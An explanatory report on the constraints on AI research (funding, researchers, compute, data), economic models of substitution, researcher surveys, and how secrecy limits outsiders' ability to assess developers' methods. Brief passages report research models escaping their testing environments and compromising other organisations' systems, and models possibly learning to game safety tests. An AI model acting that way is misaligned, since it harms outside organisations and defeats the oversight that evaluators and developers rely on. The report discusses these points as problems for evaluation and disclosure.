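# How funding constraints and secrecy shape the pace of AI research and the ability to assess developers' methods

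## What limits research, and what outsiders can see

Universities and public laboratories do some of the research into better ways to build, train and test artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but the most capable systems come from a small number of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which publish only part of what they do. This section covers what holds the research back, whether money, skilled people, computing power or something else, and how much outsiders can find out about what a company did and whether it works. The limits on research affect how fast AI is likely to improve and what a government could do to speed it up or slow it down. Access to information matters to regulators, customers and other researchers, who must take a developer's account on trust wherever they cannot check it.

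### The inputs to research

An AI project uses five inputs that people often confuse. Money is the most general, since it pays for much of the rest. Researcher time is the skilled labour the project uses, counted in person-years. Calendar time is how long the project takes. Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems. It is often counted in GPU-days. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the chip that does most of this computing, and a GPU-day is one GPU running for one day. Data is the text, images or other examples from which a system learns.

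Researcher time and calendar time need separate names because adding researchers does not always shorten a project. Twenty person-years could mean twenty people working for one year or two people working for ten. If the experiments can run side by side, the larger team finishes far sooner. If each experiment takes a month and its design depends on the previous result, twelve experiments take a year however many people work on them.

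*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on AI systems that help to improve AI, divides compute by use into experimental compute (for trying out ideas), training compute (for building models) and inference compute (for running finished models, some of which now do research). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went on the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data and other exploratory work.

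Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of good data could slow progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an argument that most advances in algorithms let developers get more out of the data they already have. If so, a shortage would matter much less.

### When one input binds

Suppose two laboratories each own 1,000 GPUs, and one researcher can design and follow enough experiments to keep 50 GPUs busy. The first laboratory has 5 researchers, who keep 250 GPUs running and leave 750 idle. Another 100 GPUs would add nothing, while another researcher would put 50 idle GPUs to work and raise the number of experiments by a fifth. The second laboratory has 60 researchers, who could keep 3,000 GPUs busy, so they queue. Another researcher would only lengthen the queue, while another 100 GPUs would raise the number of experiments by a tenth.

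The binding constraint is researcher time in the first laboratory and compute in the second. A binding constraint is the input that would speed up the work most if there were a little more of it. The idea has a long history in economics. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) turned it into a practical method for countries, which is to find the obstacle whose removal would help growth most and start there instead of reforming everything at once.

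The binding constraint on research can change. If the first laboratory hires 15 more people, its 20 researchers will use all 1,000 GPUs, and adding only researchers or only GPUs after that won't help much. The natural way to compare the two is by how much each extra dollar spent on them would speed up the work.

The example is more rigid than real research, where people short of one input make do with another. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) set out both sides of this. Researchers with few GPUs can choose their experiments more carefully or run them at a small scale, so labour can stand in for compute. Sceptics hold that ideas eventually need large, expensive tests that cleverness can't replace. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution.

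What limits research also varies with the kind of work. When CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, surveyed more than four hundred AI researchers, more of them named talent than compute as a limit on which projects they pursued, but the heaviest users of compute worried more about compute. It is therefore usually better to ask what limits a particular approach, meaning a line of research with its own methods, than what limits AI research as a whole. An approach in which experts write facts and rules by hand may gain almost nothing from GPUs that would greatly help a team training large neural networks.

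### Why "money, not compute" is ambiguous

A laboratory that is short of compute can usually rent or buy more, so a shortage of compute is usually a shortage of money. The director of the second laboratory above could say "we need GPUs" or "we need money for GPUs" and mean the same thing. People sometimes claim that money, and not compute, limits AI research, but the distinction matters in only two situations. In the first, extra money would do the most good if the laboratory spent it on something else, such as salaries or expert-written training data. In the second, nobody will sell more compute at any price within the period that matters, so compute is the limit however rich the laboratory is.

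One example of this ambiguity is an article in The Information, a technology news outlet, about a panel on AI finance. According to the article, capital had replaced compute as the primary bottleneck. The panellists were executives of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which sell computing capacity, and the capital was for building data centres. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, estimates that these cost up to $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity. The shortage was therefore of money for compute, which has no bearing on whether a laboratory should hire more people.

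Supply, rather than money, sometimes limits AI research, at least for a time. Tech Brew (2026) described a supply crunch in April 2026, when the head of a cloud infrastructure firm said that the power available through 2026 was "already all spoken for". A buyer arriving then with plenty of money might still have had to wait. Supply could also become the limit in the longer run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If both rates held, a company that began with a tenth of the world's stock would own all of it in about eight years. Well before that, its growth would depend on how many chips the world's factories make.

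Whether funding limits research also depends on how far ahead one looks. Anthropic's finances became much easier to see in October 2026, when the company filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), before offering shares to the public. Drawing on the filing, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reported that the company had about $131 billion on hand and compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, and would need still more compute. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, noted that only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash at the end of June. Lack of money is therefore unlikely to hold Anthropic back over the next few months. It could do so over the years in which the $800 billion falls due, because the commitments are about six times the cash, and Williams estimates that annual revenue must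 reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover them. Epoch AI's case study of the company, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), similarly concludes that financing is unlikely to be the *immediate* obstacle to more compute.

Outsiders cannot tell from these totals how a company divides its resources internally. A team with an unfashionable idea can be short of staff and GPUs even at one of the world's richest companies.

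### Four things an outsider may want to do

Suppose a company announces a new training method. It reports that a model trained this way, with half the compute the old method needed, scored 80 percent on a mathematics exam. An outsider might want to use this announcement in four ways, each of which requires different information.

If she wants to confirm the result, she can check the exam score without knowing the method, but she needs access to the model and a fresh set of questions. The questions have to stay private, or the company could train on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators (outside bodies that test a developer's models or review its claims) therefore have secrets of their own to protect. The claim about compute is harder to confirm, because she can't learn how many GPU-days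 went into the model by talking to it. She needs the company's computing records. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that even access to models is often limited, and that evaluators often get limited information and little time.

She might want to replicate the result by carrying out the method herself and seeing whether she also reaches 80 percent. For this she needs the full recipe, the training data or something close to it, and enough compute to run the whole method, but not the company's model. A university group that lacks either the recipe or the GPUs can't replicate the result.

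Judging whether the method is sound is a separate task. It requires knowing how many versions the company trained before it picked the one it announced, whether the exam questions appeared in the training data, and whether the engineers tuned the old method as carefully as the new one. This information is in the experiment logs, including the records of failed runs. Replication can miss flaws in the method, since anyone who trains on the same leaked questions will also get a model that scores 80 percent.

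Assessing safety methods requires examining even more. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. A test of the finished model cannot show that. Even outsiders who could read every log would lack an agreed standard for judging them. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and that when a model does well on a company's tests, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to game them.

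Lastly, she might want to learn from the work so that she can use the idea elsewhere, which may require only a sentence of explanation. If the trick was to show the model easy problems before hard ones, knowing that could be more useful to another researcher than a month of access to the model. A list of what the company tried without success could be nearly as useful.

All four aims depend on the outsider knowing there is something to ask about. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got beyond their intended testing environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting this but observes that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it.

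### Forms of secrecy, and the reasons for them

A company can keep its AI research secret without any legal protection by leaving it in internal documents. It can also rely on trade secret law, which covers commercially valuable information that a firm protects by not disclosing it. The law gives the firm a remedy against theft, but generally not against a rival who works out the same thing independently. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids a person or organization to reveal certain information, so it can prevent someone who has already seen the evidence from disclosing it.

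A narrower redaction right lets a developer remove material from an outside reviewer's report before the reviewer publishes it. The evaluator METR, for example, published a redacted assessment of Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic keeps the right to review and approve reports by evaluators that are new to its models, while OpenAI says it usually removes secret details and lets reviewers state when the cuts were large.

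Governments classify some information, restricting it to people with a security clearance. Officials can also withhold a document without classifying it. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described an unpublished US framework for deciding which advanced models companies may release. The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the records and sued for them. The government handed over 132 pages, which Marcus said revealed the framework only "very partly".

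Some of the reasons developers give for secrecy are strong. One is commercial. If nine-tenths of a research compute budget goes on finding out what works, a rival who learns the answer can avoid most of that expense, an argument Epoch AI makes about the cost of copying the leading developers. A related worry is security. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to competitors. Developers also want to prevent misuse, since a detailed account of how testers got a model to break into a computer network could serve as instructions for an attacker.

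The remaining reason for secrecy is a wish to avoid speeding up rivals, for the sake of safety rather than commercial advantage. Some people in the industry think that AI is already advancing too fast to be safe. A developer who believes this has reason to withhold a method that halves the cost of training, even if publishing it would not hurt the company. It is very hard for outsiders to tell this motive from the commercial one, because in either case the developer doesn't publish the method.

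These reasons count heavily against letting the outsider learn the method or replicate it, and much less against letting her confirm an exam score. Her remaining aim, judging soundness, is the hard case. A source with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

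### Where the two questions meet

If laboratories keep their spending, staffing and methods secret, outsiders cannot tell what limits their progress. For example, an outsider who knew only that the two hypothetical laboratories each owned 1,000 GPUs could not tell which was short of staff and which was short of chips.

Whitfill and Wu had limited data when they tried to estimate how easily compute and researchers replace each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They took the ratio of research compute to training compute from one press report, which put it at 1 to 3 for OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to all four companies in every year back to 2014. Their headcounts came from PitchBook, a commercial database, and did not separate researchers from operations staff. They filled many gaps in the wage data from job postings and sites such as Glassdoor. Two versions of their model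 gave opposite answers, and they advise caution about both. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used nine-tenths of its research and development compute in 2024 on something other than final training runs, which looks very different from a ratio of 1 to 3. The estimates may differ only because they separate research from training in different ways, but outsiders do not have the accounts they would need to check.

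Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose some of their spending. Two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, went public in January 2026, and Epoch AI used their filings to calculate that, over parts of 2025, research and development compute cost about three times as much as staff at Minimax and two and a half times as much at Z.ai. For Anthropic in the same year, Epoch AI had only press reports and could not separate staff from other costs. Anthropic has since disclosed its compute spending in its own filing, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports the figure for the first half of 2026. But even good accounts record only what a company has already spent, and identifying what most limits its research requires knowing what additional spending would achieve. A company might spend three times as much on compute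 as on people because it needs compute most, or because it cannot find the people it would like to hire.

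## Economic models of money, researcher time and compute

To estimate what extra spending on research would achieve, economists use a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A common one for AI research has two inputs:

Y = (a·L^r + (1−a)·C^r)^(1/r)

Y is research output, L is researcher time and C is the compute available for experiments. The weight a, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much researcher time counts relative to compute. The exponent r sets how well one input can stand in for the other, and is easier to interpret when converted into the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1−r). If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that wants the same output as cheaply as possible will raise its compute per researcher by s percent. Economists call the inputs complements when s is below 1 and substitutes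 when it is above 1. When s is exactly 1, r is zero and the formula is undefined because it divides by zero, but as s approaches 1 the formula approaches the Cobb–Douglas form, L^a·C^(1−a).

Suppose a = 0.5 and a laboratory starts with one unit of each input, so that output is also one. It then increases its researcher time tenfold by hiring, but buys no more compute. If s = 0.5, then r = −1 and output is 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5), or about 1.8. Further hiring moves the first term in the brackets toward zero, so output always stays below two.

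| s | Output with 10 times the researcher time | Output with unlimited researcher time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | no limit |

Inputs can be complements and still leave room for output to grow a lot. In the row for 0.8, the ceiling is sixteen times the starting output, and a laboratory might take many years to get near it.

Money affects output through researcher time and compute, so it has no separate term in the formula. After the tenfold hiring, one more unit of compute adds 100 times as much output as one more unit of researcher time if s = 0.5, ten times as much if s = 1, and about three times as much if s = 2. Compute is therefore the binding constraint and the better use of extra money in all three cases, especially when s is low, unless a unit of compute also costs far more than a unit of researcher time.

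### Estimating s from what companies bought

Whitfill and Wu estimated s from its definition. Using 27 observations, each for one company in one year, they compared compute per employee with the cost of an employee relative to the price of compute, allowing for fixed differences between companies. Their baseline estimate of s was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes.

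The second version measures compute as the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute used to train its models. Researchers may need experiments close in size to the best current models, because a test that is convincing for a small model may not be convincing for one a thousand times larger. With this measure, the estimate of s is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If s is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

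The two versions disagree because the price of compute fell relative to wages while the price of a frontier experiment rose. If a GPU-hour halves in price but the best models come to need ten times as many GPU-hours, an experiment at the scale of those models costs five times as much. Over the decade in the data, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. When compute is measured in GPU-hours, its price was falling, so the growing share suggests that companies could substitute it for labor. The same trend suggests that they could not manage without compute when it is measured in frontier experiments, because the price of those was rising.

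The answer therefore depends mainly on a judgement about what research needs, which Whitfill and Wu had to make before running any regression. They offer one statistical reason to doubt the baseline. If it were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, but it did. This reason is weaker than it looks because they assume that research compute is always a third of training compute. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the second regression, which automatically produces much of its near-perfect fit (an R² of 0.98). The assumption also holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they concede that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

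The baseline estimate is not very stable either. Using only the data from 2020 onwards lowers s to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is too imprecise to tell substitutes from complements. Calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this one falls below 1, the threshold between substitutes and complements in their theory. With a = 0.5, ten times the researcher time would multiply output by 4.6 if s is 2.58 and by 2.9 if s is 0.89, but would not increase output if s is zero.

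The method is also valid only if companies buy the cheapest mix of inputs at market prices. A company does not meet this condition if it cannot get the chips it wants or receives computing capacity as part of an investment deal.

Analysts writing in 2026 have tended to assume a value for s instead of estimating a new one. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research uses a Cobb–Douglas formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, which fixes s at 1. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain in labour as one worth as much to the company as having every employee do everything, meetings included, four times as fast. It describes a gain of that size from Anthropic's Mythos model as very unlikely. Under the formula, a fourfold gain with compute unchanged would make progress only about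 2.1 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold gain.

### Where the money goes

Spending figures give a rough check on such numbers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, based on press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years, so Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years and doubled the $1 billion. The reports drew on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. The cost of the final training runs is even less certain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed that between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives about $130 million and multiplying the high ends gives $1.2 billion, though both extremes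 are unlikely.

Those reports apparently also explain why Whitfill and Wu's ratio of one to three looks so different: OpenAI seems to have counted a great deal of exploratory work as "training". Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated Epoch AI's calculation for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Final runs took 9.6 percent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. A wrong ratio would do no harm to Whitfill and Wu's estimates if it were equally wrong everywhere. A ratio that varies this much between companies could distort them, especially in the frontier version. (Cheryl Wu is an author of both papers.)

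The three percentages are uncertain. Denain and Wu estimate that one video model cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, and it makes up about 40 percent of MiniMax's total for final runs. They had expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since such companies can copy what worked elsewhere. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai does not. Epoch AI has since argued that copying clearly hasn't removed the need for experiments, because both companies still spend much more on them than on final runs.

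The same companies' filings allow a rough estimate of how much of the cost of development goes to staff. If that cost is staff plus research and development compute, staff accounted for about 25 percent of it at MiniMax and 28 percent at Z.ai, based on Epoch AI's figures for parts of 2025. Both figures are probably too high, because some of the staff do not develop models. At Anthropic, the share was at most 41 percent in 2025, because staff and all other non-compute costs came to $2.9 billion, compared with $4.1 billion for training compute.

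In a Cobb–Douglas model, a company that minimises its costs spends the fraction a of its research budget on labour. The labour shares in the few accounts available are well below Greenblatt's 0.55. That doesn't refute his formula, which concerns people working faster, because one researcher at double speed is usually worth more than two who must coordinate. Companies may also already have been using some of the compute to do researchers' work. But his exponents are a judgement, and the accounts do not obviously support them.

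The newest figures are much larger but less detailed, because they are totals that include serving customers as well as research. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

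### When compute can buy researcher time

Until recently, L included only people's time. Once AI systems do research, a company can also get researcher time by running more copies of them, so part of its compute budget in effect pays for labor. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson tracks how much OpenAI's researchers use AI systems that write and run code, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. Doubling every month would multiply use by about 4,000 in a year, so the pace can't last long. Use is also a weak measure of how much research gets done.

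AI researchers run on chips that could otherwise be used for experiments. Suppose the laboratory with one unit of each input gets ten times the researcher time by reassigning half its experimental compute to AI systems. Output rises 3.7-fold if s = 2 and 2.2-fold if s = 1. If s = 0.5, output falls by about 5 percent, because ten times as many researchers are waiting for half as many experiments. A sensible laboratory would not make that trade, but no other division of its compute would get it past the ceiling.

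Whitfill and Wu add a feedback loop. They suppose that algorithms improve at a speed of θ·A^φ·Y^λ, where A is the present quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress: below 1, each further percentage gain gets harder to find. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the algorithms further. With all hardware fixed, growth becomes explosive under these conditions:

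- if s is above 1, when φ + λ is greater than 1;
- if s equals 1, when φ + a·λ is greater than 1;
- if s is below 1, only when φ alone is greater than 1.

With the invented values φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and a = 0.5, the sums are 1.2 in the first case and 0.85 in the second, so the same assumptions about ideas give an explosion when s is above 1 and none otherwise. Whitfill and Wu find φ > 1 fairly implausible, because a constant human staff would then be enough to set off an explosion. This is why so much of the debate is about s. Research can still speed up greatly without an explosion, as with the sixteenfold ceiling at s = 0.8.

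Human labour could limit AI research before compute does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats it as a separate possible bottleneck, which appears if AI agents can do only some parts of the research process. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this possibility by dividing research into complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. In the model, better technology both shrinks the human-only share and gets more AI work out of each chip. The paper deliberately leaves out shortages of experimental and training compute, so its conditions for runaway progress concern only the replacement of human labour.

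The distinction between labour and experiments also matters for explaining past acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the company's recent acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive also has a strong incentive to buy them more experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, if AI doubles labour and the company doubles research compute in response, progress doubles, but labour accounts for only 55 percent of the gain in logarithmic terms. Tadepalli's own calculation puts AI's share below half. He concludes that this favours regulations that restrict research compute, because holding it fixed would remove much of the acceleration.

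### Does compute become the bottleneck?

Sceptics of a rapid, software-driven takeoff argue that AI can multiply ideas and code within months, but the supply of chips cannot grow that fast. If the decisive experiments must be large, even a million automated researchers will have to wait for the same limited computing power.

One reply is that researchers can run smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this in their frontier version as a multiplier. If results at a thousandth of full size predict results at full size, the same compute allows a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed multiplier changes neither their estimate of s nor their conditions for an explosion. The reply is strongest if AI researchers keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests, so that the multiplier grows.

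The historical evidence on this is mixed. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in the main training stage of two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each. Among innovations that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year, which supports the sceptics. Yet he also concluded that capping researchers' compute would be unlikely to slow innovation much on its own, which suggests that many useful ideas came from modest experiments. But counting innovations gives a minor refinement the same weight as a breakthrough. Epoch AI notes recent evidence that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes whose benefit grows with the scale of training. Small tests would be most likely to undervalue these changes.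 Epoch AI also warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten.

AI systems might also choose experiments better. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. If half of a laboratory's experiments are currently wasted and better judgement could eliminate all the waste, the maximum output from its compute would double. This gain would be substantial but could happen only once, and laboratories run experiments partly because nobody can predict the results.

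More efficient algorithms are a third possible solution, because they reduce the computation each run needs. They help if the goal is fixed, such as making a model of today's ability cheaper, but they may not help at the frontier. Whitfill and Wu point out that an algorithm that doubles the value of research compute also doubles the value of the compute used to train the company's largest model. If the company uses the gain to build a better model, and its experiments have to grow with that model, it can run no more frontier experiments than before.

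Much of this dispute also depends on the assumption that hardware stays fixed, which is reasonable over a few months but wrong over several years. If s = 0.5 and researcher time is unlimited, output is twice the compute, in the units of the worked example, so it grows as fast as compute does. At a company that quadruples its research compute every year, output would also quadruple every year. A compute bottleneck of this kind would tie the pace of research to the supply of chips and the money to buy them. Epoch AI found that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, which suggests that the pace could stay fast for some time.

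### Many approaches in one number

Better data would narrow some of these disagreements. The estimates of s come from four companies, and outsiders do not know even the basic inputs at some of the largest developers. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from the equivalent of about 1 million H100 chips to 2.5 million, because Google does not say how it divides its chips between the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other uses of AI. Chan and colleagues want companies to track the number of researchers, how compute is divided between uses, and the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. They consider all three relatively straightforward to collect and suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the last two. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that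 developers publish how they allocate compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

Even if every company provided full accounts, using one value of s for all of AI research would still be a problem. Suppose a company works on two approaches, one that needs exactly 10 GPUs per researcher and one that needs exactly 100. Neither can use a different mix, so s is zero within each approach. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, the company moves its researchers from the first approach to the second. An economist who sees only the company's totals finds that compute per researcher has risen by up to tenfold and concludes that compute substitutes easily for people. But the company has replaced one kind of research with another. More GPUs would not have helped a researcher in the abandoned approach, and the company-wide estimate of s would not reflect this.

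## What researchers say limits their work

Researchers know which experiments they gave up on and why, information that company accounts don't record. Several groups have asked researchers what limits their work, and some answers point to a shortage of skilled people while others point to a shortage of compute. These differences come mostly from who responded and what they were asked.

### The Georgetown survey

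CSET ran its survey in June and July 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It drew its sample from two lists (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024, *Resource Democratization*). One had 27,172 people at American institutions who had published in any of 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. The other had 3,894 people in industry, found on LinkedIn by job title or because they worked at an AI start-up. 410 people finished the survey and another 123 answered part of it. If everyone on both lists got an invitation, the response rate was about 1.7 percent. Two-thirds of those who finished worked in universities. CSET also collected 47 responses through its own networks but left them out of the analysis. Adding them did not change the core results, but this is a weak check because those people were volunteers too.

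Respondents each picked the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field, then rated how important different resources were to its success. Ninety percent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data. These ratings don't show which resource limits researchers' work, because a team can consider talent essential and already have enough of it.

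If the budget of their current or latest project doubled, about 52 percent of respondents would first hire people, either researchers or programmers and engineers. About a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. These answers come closer to showing what limits their work, but they still depend on who pays for what. Eighty-two percent of the academics used their institution's own hardware, and someone who gets GPUs that way may prefer to spend a grant on people even when GPUs are scarce.

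The team also asked how often in the past two years a lack of compute, data or available researchers had made respondents reject, abandon or revise a project. Lack of compute was the least common of the three reasons for rejecting or abandoning a project. It was a much more common reason for revising one, about as common as a lack of researchers but less common than a lack of data. Seventy-six percent of respondents had revised projects for lack of compute at least "sometimes", while 43 percent had never rejected one for that reason.

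This pattern makes sense if researchers can usually shrink a project to fit their GPUs, by training a smaller model or running three versions of an experiment instead of ten. It is harder to proceed with half a dataset or without the one person who understands the method. A count of rejected projects therefore understates how much a lack of compute limits research, because the smaller project may answer a less interesting question.

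In the survey by Gelles and colleagues, academics reported spending less than industry researchers on compute for their most compute-intensive project, but the two groups did not differ significantly in GPU-hours. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that the academics may have used slower chips. An A100, a chip built for data centres, can do more than four times as many calculations per second as an RTX 3090, a desktop GPU common in universities. Academics were also more likely to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it, but they were not significantly more worried about the next decade. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm that summarised the survey, 35 percent of academics named better computing as a significant reason to move to industry, while 70 percent named pay.

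### Researchers who had already adapted

In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita say that many of the findings surprised them. They explain that academics without much compute had already adapted by choosing subfields and projects that need little of it. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked" and thought there were several lifetimes' worth of them.

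This selection affects nearly every number in the survey. A student who wants to train language models from scratch but can't might instead become an expert on analysing small ones. If a survey asked her five years later what she needed most, she might say a good collaborator. That would be true of her current work, but more compute at the start might have led her to work on something else. Others with the same problem may have left for industry or never entered the field. Gelles and Kinoshita accept that more compute could still help the next set of researchers, or make it possible to solve problems that are currently out of reach.

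An earlier survey hints at the same adaptation. In July 2021, Lee, Puerto and colleagues surveyed 312 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, for *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023). Researchers at small companies were among those with the fewest GPUs, yet had the least trouble running their experiments.

Overall, 57.4 percent of the NLP researchers said that in the past year a lack of compute had stopped them from running experiments important to one of their projects. This is compatible with the Georgetown result. If 43 percent of the Georgetown respondents had never rejected a project for lack of compute, the other 57 percent had done so at least occasionally. The surveys differ mainly in that Georgetown's also asked about talent and data, which were more common obstacles. Lee and colleagues asked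 only about compute, so their survey can't show whether it was the main limit.

They also found that a few participants had access to most of the GPUs. Of the 229 who gave a number, 15 had access to more than 100 GPUs each and accounted for about 86 percent of the total. Comparing typical academics with typical industry researchers can easily miss a gap that exists mainly among those with the most GPUs.

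In the Georgetown data, the university researchers who used the most compute worried most about getting enough of it in future. Gelles and colleagues warn that a public programme offering compute to everyone might therefore mostly help people who already use a lot of it.

### Since ChatGPT

The survey made an exception for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. It concluded that compute limited progress on the most general models, but that this constraint affected only a small minority of researchers. That minority soon grew. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found that papers about foundation models rose from 2 percent of those accepted at eight major conferences in 2022 to 35 percent in 2024.

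Only 13 percent of these papers concerned pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge general dataset. Most of the others adapted existing models or studied how to run them, which takes far fewer GPUs, and the median accepted paper used four. It is therefore premature to conclude that a third of the field is now short of compute.

Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors, whose median project had four contributors and lasted 123 days. Over that time, four GPUs running continuously at $2 an hour each would cost about $24,000. Four people working full time would put in about 1.3 person-years, which would cost about $67,000 at $50,000 a year each. Many contributors surely worked part time, so the real gap may be smaller. Still, the cost of labour makes it understandable that people running projects like these would spend extra money on hiring.

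The later surveys did not repeat the Georgetown questions, so they can't show directly whether talent still comes first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 authors that asked about the whole field rather than respondents' own work. One question asked how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with only half as much of some input. On average, respondents thought progress would have slowed most if the cost of computing had fallen less, and least if researcher effort or progress in algorithms had been halved.

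The apparent reversal in that ranking rests on an uneven comparison. Respondents were asked to imagine half as much researcher effort, but for computing they were asked to imagine costs falling half as far on a logarithmic scale. If costs had fallen a hundredfold, they had to imagine a tenfold fall, which would leave computing ten times as expensive as it actually became. That looks worse than losing half the researchers. Grace and colleagues also received suspiciously many answers of exactly 0 or 100 percent, which suggests that some people misunderstood the question.

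An older example shows how much wording can matter. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked experts how unlimited computing would affect the pace of AI research, but did not ask about unlimited talent or data. They found that 51.2 percent expected the pace to at least double. Almost half therefore expected a smaller effect, which suggests that compute was not the only constraint on the field.

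### Money against calendar time

Limited compute can also slow a project down. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, studied this problem for pre-training, which many academics assume they can't afford. In April 2024 they surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions, recruiting them by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and some of the better-equipped could keep four for weeks. Eighty-five percent had no budget for renting GPUs in the cloud. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower, and one reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a US National Science Foundation workshop report, also describes significant delays on shared university machines.

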